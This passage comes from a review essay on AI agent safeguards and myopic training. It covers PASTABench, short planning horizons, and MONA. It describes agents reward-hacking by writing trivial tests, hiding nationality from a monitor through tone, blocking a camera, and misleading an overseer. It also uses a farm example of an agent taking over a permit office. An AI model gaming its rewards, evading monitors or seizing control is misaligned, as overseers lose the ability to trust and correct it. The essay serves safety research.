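A guardrail can thus improve its safety score just by obstructing the agent. Comparing it with one that blocks the same number of actions at random would show how much its risk judgments contribute to the score. The results also differed between agents. Compared with normal forecasts, unrelated, empty or damaged explanations raised the safety score for GLM-5.3-Flash but lowered it for Gemini-3.7-Flash.

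These results are compatible with those for Vanguard, which became less safe without its forecast, because the two experiments changed different things. Xiong and colleagues removed the forecast before the model judged the risk, so the verdict itself could change, whereas Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation after that judgment. A forecast can help a guardrail decide what to block even if the agent makes little use of it.

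Testing the proposed action in a copy of the environment shows its true result but nothing that happens afterward, so it separates the effect of truncation from that of model error. The safety score was no higher than with ordinary forecasts, and agents still broke rules later in the run. More accurate prediction of the next step would therefore not have been enough.

### When should a safeguard step in?

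A guardrail that acts too late may fail to prevent harm, and one that acts at the first suspicious word interrupts useful work. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2026) tests this timing on 1,139 simulated runs. It marks two points in each run: the first visible sign of the risk and the turn at which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. The guardrail should stop the agent at or after the first point but before the second.

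In one example, an agent learns that some files are labeled critical and later tries to delete a batch of files without asking for confirmation. The right time to intervene begins when the agent learns of the label and ends just before the deletion. For the car, it would begin when the obstacle came into view and end when the remaining distance fell to the stopping distance.

The best of 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped at the right time and correctly identified the type of risk in 40.7% of runs. On average, the models stopped too early in 46.6% of runs and too late in 0.4%. Every run contained a hazard, so a monitor that stopped every run on the first turn would never stop too late, and the low rate of late stops therefore does not show that the models understood the risks.

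Sun and colleagues found that models often reacted to alarming words. When the researchers replaced words such as "transfer", "steam" and "knife" with neutral ones but left the danger unchanged, 115 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's premature stops moved into the right window, compared with only 25 to 27 for each of the three open-weight models in the comparison. The 16 models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

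Studies disagree about whether an earlier stop is better. Lin and colleagues count any stop before the first hazardous action as a success and treat more steps of warning as an improvement. PASTABench counts a stop before the first sign of risk as a mistake. DreamGuard's average lead of 3.6 steps could therefore reflect both useful foresight and premature stops.

An early intervention disrupts the task less if the guardrail can correct the action and let the agent continue. *From Refusal to Recovery* describes guardrails based on control theory that replace risky actions with safe ones. In simulated driving and online retail, these guardrails steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while preserving task performance.

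### Harm designed to come late

These studies use different agents, tasks and definitions of safety, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Together, they give good evidence that checking an agent's actions before it carries them out can prevent many violations during a run. The evidence that prediction is responsible is weaker. The strongest comes from Vanguard, where adding forecasts halved the remaining unsafe outcomes. However, TS-Guard performed almost as well as DreamGuard without forecasting, and the tests with corrupted forecasts show that blocking alone can raise a safety score.

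None of the tests measures harm that appears after the run. DreamGuard's training data gives every step of a run a target of zero if the recording contains no hazardous action. If an agent made a change that caused damage a month later, and nobody had marked the change itself as hazardous, the guardrail would learn to allow it. Vanguard has a similar limit because it learns to predict the rest of the agent's run, not what happens to the computer afterwards.

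PASTABench does not fill this gap because every run includes an early warning sign by design. An attacker who wants to delay the harm would try to avoid such signs, and might also tamper with the forecasts, as Imgrund and colleagues did with a text-based world model.

SafePred is better suited in principle to catching late harm, because its world model can describe effects that appear long after the task ends. But it blocks an action only if the predicted effect breaks a written rule. It would catch the change of Python version only if the world model predicted damage to other services that depend on the old version, and the rules covered that damage. If the developers had thought of this danger in advance, they could have banned changes to the system's Python version, and a guardrail that makes no predictions could have enforced the ban.

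## Is a planner that looks less far ahead safer?

Most of the remedies so far involve looking further ahead. Some safety researchers instead propose shortening the planner's own horizon. An agent that ignores everything beyond the next few steps has no reason to begin a long scheme, such as gradually taking control of the systems that supervise it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) names long-term planning as a source of catastrophic risk because seizing control is often the best strategy for reaching a goal. But a short-horizon agent also has no reason to avoid harm that occurs beyond its horizon.

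### Holtman's short-sighted agent

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only *N* steps ahead, replanning before each action as in model predictive control. Engineers usually keep rollouts short to save computing time, but Holtman does so to limit what a very capable agent will attempt.

Holtman gives three reasons why planning only *N* steps ahead could make an agent safer. The agent never develops capabilities that would help it only after *N* steps, so its supervisors can interpret its actions more easily. Mistakes in its reward function about the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. And if the agent ever came into open conflict with people, they could exploit its short-sightedness, as Friedel did with the chess computers.

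*Open Problems in Myopia*, which Evan Hubinger co-wrote, describes an agent whose task is to imitate a person. If the agent cared about later scores, it might imitate badly now to make later imitation easier, which it would not do if it cared only about the present step.

Holtman's second reason also shows the design's weakness, because a correct penalty for harm after step *N* doesn't affect the agent either.

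### A farm that ruins a town's water

Suppose an AI agent runs the pumps on a farm that shares an underground water reserve with a town. The reserve holds 200 units, and rain adds 10 each month. The agent can pump 10 or 30 units a month and earns one point per unit. If the level falls below 150, salt water starts to seep in and nobody can stop it. Six months later, the water is permanently unusable.

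The agent's third option is to stop pumping for four months while it gains control of the office that issues water permits, and then take 100 units a month from other towns.

| Plan | Points over 3 months | Points over 60 months |
|---|---|---|
| Pump 10 units a month | 30 | 600 |
| Pump 30 units a month | 90 | 270 |
| Take over the permit office | 0 | 5,600 |

An agent that plans 60 months ahead takes over the permit office, but one that plans three months ahead doesn't, because the takeover earns nothing in that time. Instead, it pumps 30 units a month, which lowers the reserve by 20 a month. The reserve drops to 140 after three months, and salt ruins the water after nine. By the time a three-month forecast first includes the ruined water, salt has been seeping in for four months. Every forecast was accurate, so the failure comes from ending the forecasts at three months.

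Planning further ahead doesn't solve the problem. Heavy pumping scores worse than careful pumping only over periods longer than 27 months, but the takeover already scores highest over six months, with 200 points against 180 for heavy pumping. As the planning horizon grows, the agent therefore chooses the takeover long before it has a reason to protect the water.

In a real system, nobody would know these figures in advance. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* objects to fixed planning horizons for this reason, since they depend on a number that is hard to set.

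### Two horizons

In this example, *N* sets both how far ahead the agent seeks rewards and how far ahead anyone considers the consequences, but a designer can separate the two. The *optimisation horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards influence the agent's choice of action. The *judgement horizon* is the period that someone considers when scoring an action. Holtman argues for a short optimisation horizon, while the harm to the town comes from a short judgement horizon.

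Suppose a hydrologist scores each month's action by how she expects it to affect the water supply over the next five years. The agent adds her score to the points for that month's water and ignores all later rewards.

| Action this month | Points for water | Hydrologist's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 10 units | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pump 30 units | 30 | −50 | −20 |
| Begin taking over the permit office | 0 | 0 | 0 |

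The agent now pumps 10 units. It avoids the takeover even if the hydrologist doesn't realise what the first month's work is for, because that work produces no water, so she sees no reason to reward it. Preventing heavy pumping is harder because she has to know about the salt.

### How MONA works

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turn this separation into a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. *Multi-step* reward hacking requires at least two actions, none of which is enough alone.

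Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action $a_t$ that maximises

$$r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\, r(s_k,a_k)\right],$$

which is the immediate reward plus the expected discounted rewards until the task ends at step $T$. MONA trains it to maximise

$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Later rewards don't appear in the formula, so training doesn't encourage the agent to prepare a hack for a later step. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

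### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the methods gave the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step could influence what the agent learned to do in the first.

In the first task, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received rewards for correct tests, but nobody checked how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way had learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code sorted the list. Across ten training runs per method, MONA received less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality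 tests.

The second task was to summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it based on the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct answer, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so the best average score without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

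The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4 with almost no penalties. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect its decisions.

The loan experiment is better evidence for short-sighted training than for far-sighted approval. The results were much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it encouraged mentions of nationality.

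The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4-by-4 grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the task ends if a camera sees this happen. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in a second box and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the data that Farquhar and colleagues released. After ordinary training, the agent used this hack 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

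Further training with MONA also taught the intended behaviour to an agent that had already learned the hack of always blocking the camera. The overseer in these runs had perfect foresight, because the researchers had computed the best way to do the task properly and derived its approval from that.

In experiments that varied the optimisation horizon, longer horizons made hacking more likely but helped the agent complete the task when the approval was inaccurate. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task. However, a short-sighted agent hacked less with no approval than with very inaccurate approval.

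### What the agent gives up

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy whose benefits its overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so MONA would have had difficulty finding it.

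An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer. If the approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each action, and training always finds the best action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Carlsmith makes a similar argument in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might deceive their trainers to gain power. Someone who wants to earn a billion dollars legally within a year may be unable to think of a plan but able to recognise a good next step. An AI that cares only about approval for each step could then help achieve the long-term goal without having that goal itself.

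Carlsmith also doubts that developers will be content with such systems. Companies want results such as higher profits in a year's time, and training an AI directly for those results may work better. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

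### Why short-sightedness is no guarantee

Training an agent for short-term reward doesn't ensure that it will be short-sighted. A language model may have acquired other aims before this training began, and Farquhar and colleagues note that it could pursue hacks its training never encouraged.

An agent that really looks only a few steps ahead can still complete a longer scheme if someone else starts it, or if the agent takes the first steps by accident. Suppose half the work of taking over the permit office is already done. The agent that plans three months ahead can then finish in two more months and earn 100 points in the third. Heavy pumping would earn it only 90 points, so it finishes the takeover.

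A shorter horizon doesn't always mean a lower score. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that considers one step scores 91, while one that considers two steps scores −91. The action that looks best over one step happens to lead to the best ending, and the one that looks best over two steps leads to a bad ending. They therefore cannot prove in general that a short horizon rules out hacks that take many steps, though they consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than planned ones.

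The size of a step also matters. The farm agent's steps last a month, but a software agent may write and run a long program as one action. If that program could take over the permit office by itself, limiting the agent to planning one step ahead would provide no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage and the overseer can judge each one accurately.

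### Approval for steps that only look good

MONA does not prevent *single-step* reward hacking, in which one bad action earns a high reward. In the programming task, the agent could write code that checks for the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) suggests that agents readily find quick gains. In text versions of simple safety tests, language models exploited flawed rewards even without further training. Reinforcement learning made this worse because the models settled on locally rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones. Giving them more precise credit for individual actions didn't solve the problem.

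The overseer's approval is also a reward, so training favours whatever earns it. On the farm, heavy pumping scores higher than careful pumping whenever the hydrologist's penalty is below 20. If the agent predicts a wet winter and persuades her to reduce the penalty from 50 to 15, heavy pumping scores 15 and careful pumping scores 10. Training then reinforces both the pumping and the misleading prediction. Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting an agent explain its actions to the overseer can make this kind of hacking more likely.

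The agent doesn't have to mislead anyone. Suppose it pumps 12 units a month, which lowers the reserve by only 2 units each time. The hydrologist may judge each month separately and see almost no harm. If she deducts less than 2 points, pumping 12 units scores higher than pumping 10. After 26 months the level is 148, and the salt begins to seep in. To prevent this, she has to consider what happens if the agent repeats the action every month.

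Carlsmith points out that a fooled overseer gets plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans designed to seize power. That is an advantage over an agent with its own long-term goal, but these plans can still cause harm, such as leaving the town without water.

### Why the overseer cannot simply wait and see

An overseer could try to judge actions better by simulating their consequences. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this in the loan task. They gave the agent's summary to a separate copy of the language model, which they did not train further, and used the score for that model's decision as the approval. Although the agent was still optimising one step at a time, it again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this led the other model to make more profitable decisions.

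The same could happen on the farm. If the hydrologist simulated five years of the agent's behaviour and scored each action by the total water it produced, she would give a high score to the first month of the permit takeover. A long rollout can help an overseer notice harm, but if approval depends on the rewards in that rollout, the agent regains its long-term incentives.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore expect that the overseer should usually predict how useful an action will be without seeing what the agent does next. The main danger is then a wrong prediction, as with SafePred's forecasts, rather than truncation. If she doesn't know that heavy pumping can let salt seep into groundwater, she doesn't penalize it, and the agent ruins the water.

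### Replacing the overseer with a learned model

People cannot score every action in a large training run, so a practical system would probably need a learned overseer. Heath tried this in Camera Dropbox with two simple models trained on recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval score was the difference between the two probabilities.

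| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The best agent with a learned overseer never hacked, but it rarely did the task properly either. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. Because the agent usually failed, it had little opportunity to hack, and with more training it might have learned either to do the task or to hack.

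Heath's method also needs recorded examples that someone has already identified as hacking. MONA was designed for hacks that nobody can recognise, and a model trained on known examples may miss those hacks too.
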